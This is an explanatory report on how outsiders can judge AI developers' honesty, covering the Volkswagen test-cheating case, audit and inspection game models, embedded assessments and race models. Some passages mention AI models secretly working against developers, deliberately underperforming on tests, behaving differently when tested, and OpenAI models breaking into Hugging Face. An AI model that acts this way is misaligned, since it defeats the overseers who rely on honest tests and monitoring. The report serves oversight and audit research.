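| 50% | 100% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Trusting observers make reports less informative for sceptical ones. Developers gain more from faking a good report when more observers believe it, so more of the careless ones do it, and sceptics can infer less from a good report. When half of observers are trusting, sceptics learn nothing from the reports. Sceptical observers also protect trusting ones, because they make faking less rewarding.

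A careless developer therefore gains by looking transparent. If it stays silent along with the rest of the industry, observers give it a 50% chance of being careful, but if they believe its fake report, they give it 100%. A company can't deceive anyone with statements that everyone ignores, but long documents, quick answers and a friendly manner towards researchers may all make observers more trusting. Outsiders should therefore give a company credit for openness only where it lets them check a claim that matters, because a deceptive company can be open about everything else without being exposed.

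### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen gave American regulators a great deal of information about its diesel cars while hiding the most important fact about them. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application must include laboratory measurements of nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, and describe anything that changes how the emission controls work. Volkswagen filed applications with signed assurances, and regulators relied on them when issuing certificates. The company advertised the cars as "clean diesel".

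Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet new American emission limits and attract enough customers. The company instead used software that detected official tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars had this software, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit in normal driving.

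Volkswagen's emissions fraud combined withholding, deceptive action and lying. The company left its test-detecting software out of its certification applications, built cars that behaved differently in the laboratory, and signed statements it knew were false. Because the cars themselves were rigged, the laboratory measurements were real, and a regulator who repeated the official test would have got the same reassuring result. Test results that look verifiable can therefore still deceive outsiders if a company can make its product behave differently during the test.

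The discovery came from research into whether diesel cars could be clean on real roads, not from a search for fraud. The ICCT, an organisation that studies transport emissions, wanted to answer that question for European governments. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove three cars in California with portable measuring equipment. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, found that one car exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times. In the official laboratory test, the same two cars emitted about half the limit or less. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, except on hilly routes.

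Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. The engines were already warm during the road tests, so cold starts couldn't account for the extra pollution, and none of the cars reported a fault. But they didn't name the cars or accuse anyone, and they warned against generalising from three vehicles. The university later identified the two high-polluting cars as Volkswagens (WVU Today, 2015).

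A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove deceit by itself. Carder told WVU Today (2017) that he would not be surprised by road emissions three or four times the laboratory level. Suppose 40% of honest diesel cars and 90% of rigged ones show a gap of that size. A regulator who was 95% confident that a manufacturer was honest should then drop only to 89%. If a fifteenfold gap appears in 1% of honest cars and 80% of rigged ones, the same regulator should drop to 19% after seeing one. But a regulator who thought cheating was impossible would stay at 100% after either result, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, and would have to attribute the gap to something else, such as faulty equipment or hilly roads.

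The ICCT told regulators about the results and alerted Volkswagen, which, according to Automotive Fleet, learned of them in March 2014. Regulators questioned Volkswagen, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) reports that the company first denied using the software, then admitted it in September 2015. The admission was incomplete. In November, after regulators found similar software in some of Volkswagen's larger engines, company officials told the EPA that this software had been in all of its American cars with those engines since 2009.

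The road tests revealed the gap, but regulators needed evidence from inside the company to prove intent. Courthouse News reports that one engineer, Liang, pleaded guilty and admitted attending a meeting at which colleagues hid the software from regulators. Volkswagen itself was convicted of obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In 2017 the company agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

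This case is easier to check than most that involve AI. Anyone could obtain one of the cars, measure its exhaust and compare the result with the legal limit. Researchers can similarly test an AI model that a company has released, and a bad result may contradict what the company has published. But these tests don't reveal whether staff reviewed changes to the training process or whether managers overruled a warning.

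### Telling deception from error or a change of plan

Suppose a developer announces in March that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and in June it releases one without testing it. The announcement may have been a mistake by a writer who misunderstood what the testing team did. The company may have meant what it said and changed its plan in May, when a rival launched a competing model. Or managers may have decided in February to skip the tests, in which case the announcement was deceptive. Outsiders see the same announcement and the same release in all three cases.

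To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need dated records of what the people responsible knew and had decided. They would also need to know what the company did when it noticed the announcement was wrong. A company that made an honest mistake can correct it. But if a company changes its plan in May and leaves its March announcement on its website, it may start deceiving people then, even though it was sincere in March.

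Private messages can provide this evidence. Crawford quotes a legal complaint against Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch, who kept a favourable public rating on a company's shares while telling colleagues by email that the shares were terrible. An analyst who was merely too optimistic would not have written that email. Without it, investors would have seen only a forecast that turned out badly.

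Outsiders can sometimes look for a pattern in a company's false statements. Honest errors should sometimes make a company look worse than it is, while deceptive statements should nearly always make it look better. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is deceptive, and then finds five false statements, all in the company's favour. If honest errors go either way equally often, five in a row would favour the company by chance about 3% of the time, so the observer should raise the probability of deception to 89%. But sincere people also make mistakes out of wishful thinking. If 80% of honest errors favour the company, the probability should rise only to 43%.

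Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks suggests that this is hard to apply. Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them, though they often failed to announce either. Hiding bad news could explain the difference, but poor record-keeping probably explains many of the other unannounced changes.

Outsiders seldom have the internal evidence that would settle such questions, because emails and meeting notes usually become public only through a lawsuit, an investigation or a leak. Without them, sworn testimony such as Murati's may not be enough. Volkswagen had also certified that its cars met a numerical limit, whereas AI companies' public statements are often too vague to contradict.

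Brundage suggests paying people who expose false claims about AI safety, for example by revealing that a company chose a misleading model to show its auditors. Rewards could bring out some of the missing evidence, though he warns that a badly designed scheme might encourage false reports or leaks of dangerous technology. Auditors with access to internal records could also look for deception. But Brundage and colleagues think only the most demanding of their four proposed audit levels could rule out serious deception, and that level isn't yet feasible.

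## Outside audits when the developer may deceive

An outside auditor can read internal records that would otherwise become public only through a lawsuit or a leak. Most observers see only the auditor's conclusion. Their trust in a favorable report should therefore depend on how likely the auditor was to find a problem and whether the auditor was free to publish it.

### What a clean audit is worth

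Suppose an auditor catches a careless developer with probability d and never faults a careful one. Out of 100 developers of each type, all the careful ones pass, and so do 100 × (1 − d) careless ones. For an observer who starts at even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(careful | clean audit) = 1 ÷ (2 − d)

| Chance of catching a careless developer (d) | Belief after a clean audit | Average squared error if the observer knows d | Average squared error if the observer assumes d is 90% |
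|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| 20% | 56% | 0.222 | 0.335 |
| 50% | 67% | 0.167 | 0.211 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.045 | 0.045 |

A clean result from a weak audit gives observers little evidence, but it does no harm if they know the audit was weak. Someone who mistakes an audit with a 20% detection rate for a thorough one will misjudge the developer by more than if they had ignored the result.

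The detection rate also depends on whether the developer is trying to deceive. Suppose half of careless developers are merely sloppy and half are dishonest, and an auditor who relies on company documents catches 80% of the sloppy ones and 10% of the dishonest ones. If 100 careful and 100 careless developers are audited, all the careful ones pass, along with 10 sloppy and 45 dishonest ones. A clean result raises an observer's belief that a developer is careful from 50% to about 65%, but more than four in five of the careless developers that pass are dishonest.

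Auditors can also miss problems at a company that hides nothing, because methods for testing AI are immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to design tests that are informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says tests become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

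Clean results also go out of date. If one in ten careful developers became careless each month and no careless one improved, an outsider who was 91% confident that a developer was careful should be only 48% confident after six months. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change.

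### How often to inspect

Audits can also discourage cheating. Suppose a developer gains 1 if it skips a required test undetected and loses 9 if an auditor catches it. The auditor inspects one time in ten and always detects cheating when it inspects. A developer that cheats then has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9, so it breaks even on average. If the auditor inspects more often, the developer loses on average by cheating.

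Inspections must be unpredictable, or the developer will behave on inspection days and cheat on the others. Suppose an inspection costs the auditor 1 and catching the developer cheating is worth 5. If the developer never cheated, the auditor would save money by not inspecting, and the developer would then start cheating. If the developer always cheated, the auditor would inspect every time, and the developer would stop cheating.

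Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. In its only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The auditor inspects one time in ten, so the developer does equally well on average whether or not it cheats. The developer cheats one time in five, so the auditor's expected gain from an inspection (20% of 5) equals its cost.

Heavier penalties do not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If a developer lost 19 when caught, the auditor would inspect only one time in twenty, and the developer would still cheat one time in five. Halving the cost of inspections, however, would halve the rate of cheating. With the original penalty, the auditor could stop the cheating altogether by committing in advance to inspect slightly more than one time in ten, even when it expects to find nothing. A contract could do this by fixing the number of visits and having their dates chosen at random.

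An auditor who sometimes misses cheating has to inspect more often to deter it. If deterrence requires a 10% chance of being caught, an auditor whose inspections catch 20% of cheating has to inspect half the time, and one whose inspections catch less than 10% can't deter it even by inspecting constantly. Secrecy weakens deterrence in the same way. If a developer can suppress half of an auditor's adverse findings and avoid any penalty for them, the auditor has to inspect twice as often.

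### Auditors who depend on the developer

An auditor who finds a problem may have reasons to keep quiet about it. Suppose publishing the problem would lose the auditor 3 units of future income from the developer, while hiding it would lose the auditor 10 units through damage to its reputation if outsiders later found out. An auditor who cares only about money will publish only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 30%. Outsiders see so little of AI companies' internal work that the chance may be much lower.

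If auditors catch 90% of careless developers but keep quiet about a third of those they catch, 40 out of 100 careless developers appear to pass. A clean report should then raise an observer's belief that the developer is careful only to 71%, compared with 91% if auditors reported every careless developer they caught.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud while earning millions in consulting fees from the company. They point out that many organisations that assess AI are small enough to become dependent on a single developer. Their staff may also own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one.

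Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the audit's result. They say this isn't enough, because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access to models. Financial auditors typically treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. AI auditors may find that limit hard to meet because there are few leading developers.

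Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Insurers have a particular interest in accurate results because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and don't yet recommend one. A different payer also wouldn't solve the access problem if the developer still decided whom to let in.

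In at least one case, auditors considered how developers would react to their report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the investigators had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that when drafting and redacting the report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. Readers can allow for this because the investigators disclosed it, but can't tell how much it changed the report.

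### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Testing several versions of a model from outside, with a little private information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled probing; practices that differ from documents; any deliberate concealment |
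| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of a model's internal workings, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selected test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; undisclosed training; long-running or sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware |
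| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues think level 1 and level 2 auditors can find honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch intentional deception. A level 1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor checks more of it directly, but assumes the areas examined are typical and the company isn't actively deceptive.

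Level 2 auditors would at least confirm that the model they test is the one the company has deployed and look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the "Volkswagen problem" of making tests deception-proof.

To catch a company that hides whole projects, an auditor needs evidence the company can't easily leave out. One option is to account for all of the company's computing power. If trustworthy records cover 97% of what its chips did, a secret training run can have used at most 3%. Brundage and colleagues say this accounting is still technically hard, so auditors at the lower levels will probably have to trust companies' own figures.

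Level 4 uses several audit teams because one may catch what another misses. Suppose each of two teams catches half of careless developers. If they work independently and both find nothing, an observer who started at 50% should be 80% confident that the developer is careful. But if the second team would miss everything the first team missed, because both read the same company documents, the observer should be only 67% confident, the same as after one team found nothing.

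Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already carry out level 1 audits and could begin level 2 in the first half of 2026. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. With significant investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but these dates were very uncertain. They roughly estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

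### Auditors inside the company

Auditors have gained deeper access since January, mostly through *embedded assessments*. In these, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually at its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators can check these sources against each other. For example, an interview might reveal that staff don't follow a written procedure, and system records could then show how often this happens.

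METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and published more detailed findings in May (METR, 2026).

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed how much time on site matters. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six there over three visits. They received a more complete set of records of the models' activity only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Charnock and colleagues note that even with the extra time, the investigators couldn't question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

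Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because AI companies often change their models and safeguards. American regulators already do this in other industries, stationing at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant and keeping a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the staff they assess, but colleagues who work elsewhere can review their findings.

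Where continuous assessment isn't possible, evaluators can use surprise visits to see how a company normally works, as inspectors do in food and drug factories. But companies may need time to vet visitors and arrange secure access. Charnock and colleagues warn against leaving the timing entirely to the developer, because it may invite evaluators only when it expects a good result.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

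Apollo's assessment is the most detailed of those announced. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.

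Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come from Apollo's own announcement. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

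Who chooses the interviewees can greatly affect what an auditor learns. Suppose two of a team's 20 members know that a manager skipped a safety test. An auditor who interviews five members at random has a 45% chance of meeting at least one of the two. If the company picks the five, it can reduce that chance to zero without telling anyone to lie.

Apollo's assessment resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, but it covers only one kind of risk. Level 3 requires the authority to examine any system or decision, and none of the four agreements, as described, gives an evaluator that authority. A clean result from these assessments would therefore be better evidence than one from outside testing alone, but it couldn't rule out deliberate concealment in areas the evaluators didn't see.

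### What evaluators may publish

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what outsiders learn from an embedded assessment:

- *Nothing*, not even that it took place.
- *A statement that it took place*, with its purpose and dates but no findings.
- *A summary report*, with the main findings, limitations and recommendations, but little of the evidence.
- *A detailed report*, with the methods, the evidence and the questions left open.

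They warn that a statement with no findings could create "a false sense of security" if people take participation as proof of good practice. If careless developers host assessments as readily as careful ones, an observer can't tell from the announcement alone which kind of developer made it.

Knowing that an assessment happened can still be useful if observers also know that a report was due. Some contracts might let the developer block publication. Suppose 10% of careful developers do so to protect trade secrets, while 80% of careless ones do so to hide bad findings. If the report doesn't appear, an observer who initially thought the developer was 50% likely to be careful should lower that probability to 11%. If the assessment hadn't been announced, observers couldn't tell a developer that blocked a report from one that had never been assessed.

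Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but the evaluators would have the final say over the rest. The developer would also have to publish its plans for acting on the recommendations. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, in exceptional cases, to the government.

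The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that in October 2026 METR and Redwood published a summary of an unfavourable review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and that OpenAI replied that the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards.

Evaluators and companies have disagreed about how much control evaluators should have over their reports. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people said Anthropic's position appeared to have changed by 8 October in talks with some evaluators.

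Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions.

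Reuters' account of the talks relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. If a company can approve a new evaluator's report, readers can't tell whether a favourable report reflects what the evaluator found or what the company allowed. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much this restricts evaluators depends on who decides what is confidential.

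### The White House Accord's deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. The Accord requires internal controls on models and an internal team to check that the controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the companies also agreed to outside audits and reviews by their boards. President Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the Accord didn't specify how evaluators should conduct their reviews.

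In December the White House announced deadlines for these commitments. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

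All six companies have promised to hire an auditor, so hiring one will show little about which of them are careful. A company that missed the deadline would stand out more. To compare the companies that met it, observers would need to know what each auditor could examine and publish, and the Accord lets the companies negotiate both.

### What a redacted report must still reveal

Companies have legitimate reasons, such as security and trade secrets, to limit what auditors publish. Reuters reports that the companies also worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to competitors. One proposal would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Charnock and colleagues also point to legal risk, noting that an American court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Without some protection, a company might refuse to let auditors in.

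The information a company most wants to protect can also be what readers need to judge the risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

A public report can leave out technical details and still let readers judge how far to trust it. It should state who the auditors were, who paid them and when they worked. It should also state what they examined, what access the company refused and whether the company chose the staff they interviewed, so that readers can estimate the detection rate. It should include the auditors' conclusions, any unresolved disagreement with the company, and whether the redactions affect those conclusions.

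Redactions matter most when a developer can use them to remove bad findings. Suppose auditors examine 100 careful developers, who all pass, and 100 careless ones, of whom they catch 90. If 60 of those 90 redact the findings without readers noticing, 70 careless developers appear to pass, including the 10 the auditors missed. A report that looks clean should then raise an observer's belief that the developer is careful from 50% to only 59%.

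Now suppose auditors must add a sentence whenever redactions affect their conclusions. The sentence appears in the reports on those 60 careless developers and on 10 careful ones with real secrets to protect. A clean report without the sentence should raise the observer's belief that the developer is careful to 90%, and a report with it should lower that belief to 14%. The average squared error falls from 0.206 to 0.088, and no company has to reveal a trade secret.

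METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report doesn't mark every omission, so readers have to trust METR's judgement about what was important.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is more detailed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the employee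 said.

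## Secrecy between rivals

Misjudging a developer may lead a regulator to treat it wrongly, but it may also lead a rival to change its own safety work, for example by cutting testing short to avoid being overtaken. Rivals' beliefs about each other therefore affect how safe their systems are, though more accurate beliefs do not always make those systems safer.

### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

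*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

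A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions, which are easiest to follow with two teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1:

- *Neither team knows any capability, even its own.* A team that cut its safety from 1 to 0.9 would win about 55% of races instead of 50%, but its AI would work only 90% of the time. Its chance of success would fall from 50% to 49%, so both teams choose complete safety.
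- *Each team knows only its own capability.* Weak teams skimp because they would otherwise probably lose. Each team's safety level is half its capability, and the stronger team still wins. The winner is therefore reckless only when both teams are weak.
- *Both teams know both capabilities.* If the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5, the laggard can win with a level just below 0.2, and prefers that gamble to losing. The leader has to cut its own level to 0.3 to prevent this. Two very capable teams can therefore both be reckless if they are close.

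The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

When μ is 2, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability estimates it with an average squared error of 0.33. Learning the rival's capability removes this error, but when enmity is 1, it also raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%. Knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk only when enmity is low and capability matters less relative to skimping on safety, as in the last row.

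Extra competitors can outweigh the benefits of ignorance. With five teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 60% even if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

### When the leader can still lose

In this model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. They call the effect of a small lead on the chance of winning the race's *decisiveness*, m:

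P(state 1 wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. The lead is state 1's score minus state 2's. A lead of 0.1 gives state 1 a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In both models, teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, and enmity increases the danger. The models differ on what happens when teams learn about their rivals. In a simulation with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it was more dangerous for teams to know both capabilities than to know only their own, but only when m was above about 6. When m is lower, luck matters more, and two evenly matched teams gain little by skimping on safety, so both soon become more careful. Teams that know only their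 own capability adjust more slowly, and a weak, reckless one wins more often.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race. These cases fit the model but don't test it well, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and South Africa's neighbours might not have built nuclear weapons even if they had known about South Africa's.

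In the missile race of the 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its strength in the hope that the United States would give up. American intelligence came to believe that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster. When the United States learned of its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This episode is better evidence about the danger of deception than about secrecy, because the Soviet Union had encouraged the false belief.

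AI developers reveal much of their capability by releasing products, but keep some of their strongest models private. Whether more openness about those models would be safer depends partly on how decisive the race is. Nobody can measure this directly, so rivals act on what they believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can increase risk.

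### Knowing a rival's strength and knowing its care

In both models, rivals learn about capability and work out each other's safety levels from it. Real developers could reveal capability without revealing safety levels, or the reverse, and the effects of each can differ.

In one example, two equally capable developers have an enmity of 0.5. Each can either take full care and build an AI that certainly works, or rush and build one that works 70% of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one rushes, that developer wins. One of them, the observer, thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is careful. A careful rival always takes full care, and a careless one always rushes.

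| Observer's choice | Value to the observer if the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Rush | 0.70 | 0.525 |

If the observer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it does better by rushing, and the risk of disaster is 30% whichever type the rival is. If the observer knew the rival's type, it would take care against a careful rival and rush against a careless one, and the average risk would fall to 15%. Without that knowledge, the observer will take care only if it is at least 78% confident that its rival is careful.

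Now suppose that a developer that rushes beats a careful one only 75% of the time. An observer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless then takes care, and the average risk is 11%. If it learns that its rival is careless, it does slightly better by rushing, so openness raises the average risk to 15%. Openness about safety work therefore helps most when a suspicious rival would otherwise have rushed, and can do harm when it reveals carelessness to a rival that would otherwise have taken care.

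Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar response when they assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters. A democracy chooses a lower safety level when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners on safety.

In this example, a careful rival wants the observer to take care because that avoids a disaster, and a careless rival wants the same because it usually wins against a careful observer. Either would therefore claim to be careful, so the observer learns nothing from the claim alone. The observer might learn something from proof, but detailed test results also show what a model can do. A developer could reassure its rival about its care and, in the same document, reveal that the race is close.

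### Leaving inspectors unsure

States have long faced a similar choice over weapons inspections. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a small state that may try to build advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The big power's leader may be someone who would attack in any case, someone who never would, or an *opportunist*, who would attack only if they thought the small state was probably unarmed.

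Suppose 20% of possible leaders would always attack, 30% never would and 50% are opportunists. The small state loses 10 if it is attacked while unarmed and 6 if it is attacked while armed. A weapons programme adds 1 to its losses and succeeds half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed state faces a 70% chance of attack and an armed one 20%. Starting a programme cuts the state's expected loss from 7 to 5.1, so it starts one.

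If the state keeps inspectors out, the big power can't tell whether the weapons programme succeeded, so success doesn't change the chance of attack. The weapons only reduce the damage from an attack, so the state gains from starting a programme only if the chance of attack is above 50%. In one equilibrium, that chance is exactly 50% and the state starts a programme only some of the time. The state then loses 5 on average, slightly less than under inspection, and the big power faces less risk that the state will arm.

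Ambiguity doesn't always benefit both sides. Opportunists sometimes attack the small state without realising it is armed, which can leave it worse off than under inspection. If weapons are cheap enough, ambiguity barely reduces arming and mainly deprives opportunists of useful information.

In models of voluntary disclosure, an armed state would let inspectors in to deter attack, so everyone would know that a state that refused was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström explain why this unravelling can fail. In their model, a big power also worries that a small state's leader is "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists. If it takes a display of weapons as a sign of such a leader, the display may provoke an attack. A developer could face a similar problem if it proved that it had a model's dangerous ability under control, because outsiders might wonder why it built a model with that ability.

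### Inspections that reveal too much

Even a state that isn't cheating may refuse inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an arms agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a large military advantage.

Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 6 if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. If the evidence is equally likely to be at any site, they have to visit a third of the sites. But if seeing more than a fifth would give the inspecting side enough information to attack successfully, no agreement can work, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

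Spies or satellites can make an agreement possible. If they already catch 20% of cheating, inspectors need to visit only 17% of the sites to raise the share caught to one in three. Between the world wars, the most successful agreement covered large warships, which states could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

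Iraq shows how this trade-off can mislead an observer. It had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and it obstructed inspectors in both periods. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Baliga and Sjöström emphasise another motive, citing evidence that Saddam refused to remove all doubt about whether he had weapons because he thought looking weak would invite attack. The two motives are compatible, and either could lead an unarmed state to behave like an armed one. If 95% of armed states and 80% of unarmed ones in Iraq's position would obstruct inspectors, an observer who starts at 50% should raise the probability of weapons only to 54% after seeing obstruction.

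The same trade-off would affect inspections of AI, because inspectors who can rule out a hidden training run may also learn how to build a better model. Audits good enough for a treaty would have to confirm compliance without revealing those methods. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI that matches human abilities. But the trade-off can change. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after political changes, such as a new leader, can make rivals more willing to risk an agreement, including one with intensive inspections.

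### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A state that can't open itself to inspection may try to show by its actions that it means no harm. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, finds that such reassurance is systematically harder than making threats.

A state that is willing to fight for a territory may lose little by threatening to do so, while a bluffer might have to back down or fight a war it doesn't want. Reassuring actions, such as withdrawing troops from a border, usually leave even a peaceful state more vulnerable, so many peaceful states won't take them. Suppose 40% of peaceful states and 30% of hostile ones would withdraw, and an observer initially thinks a state is equally likely to be peaceful or hostile. Seeing the state withdraw should raise the observer's confidence that it is peaceful to only 57%, and seeing it stay should lower that confidence to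 only 46%.

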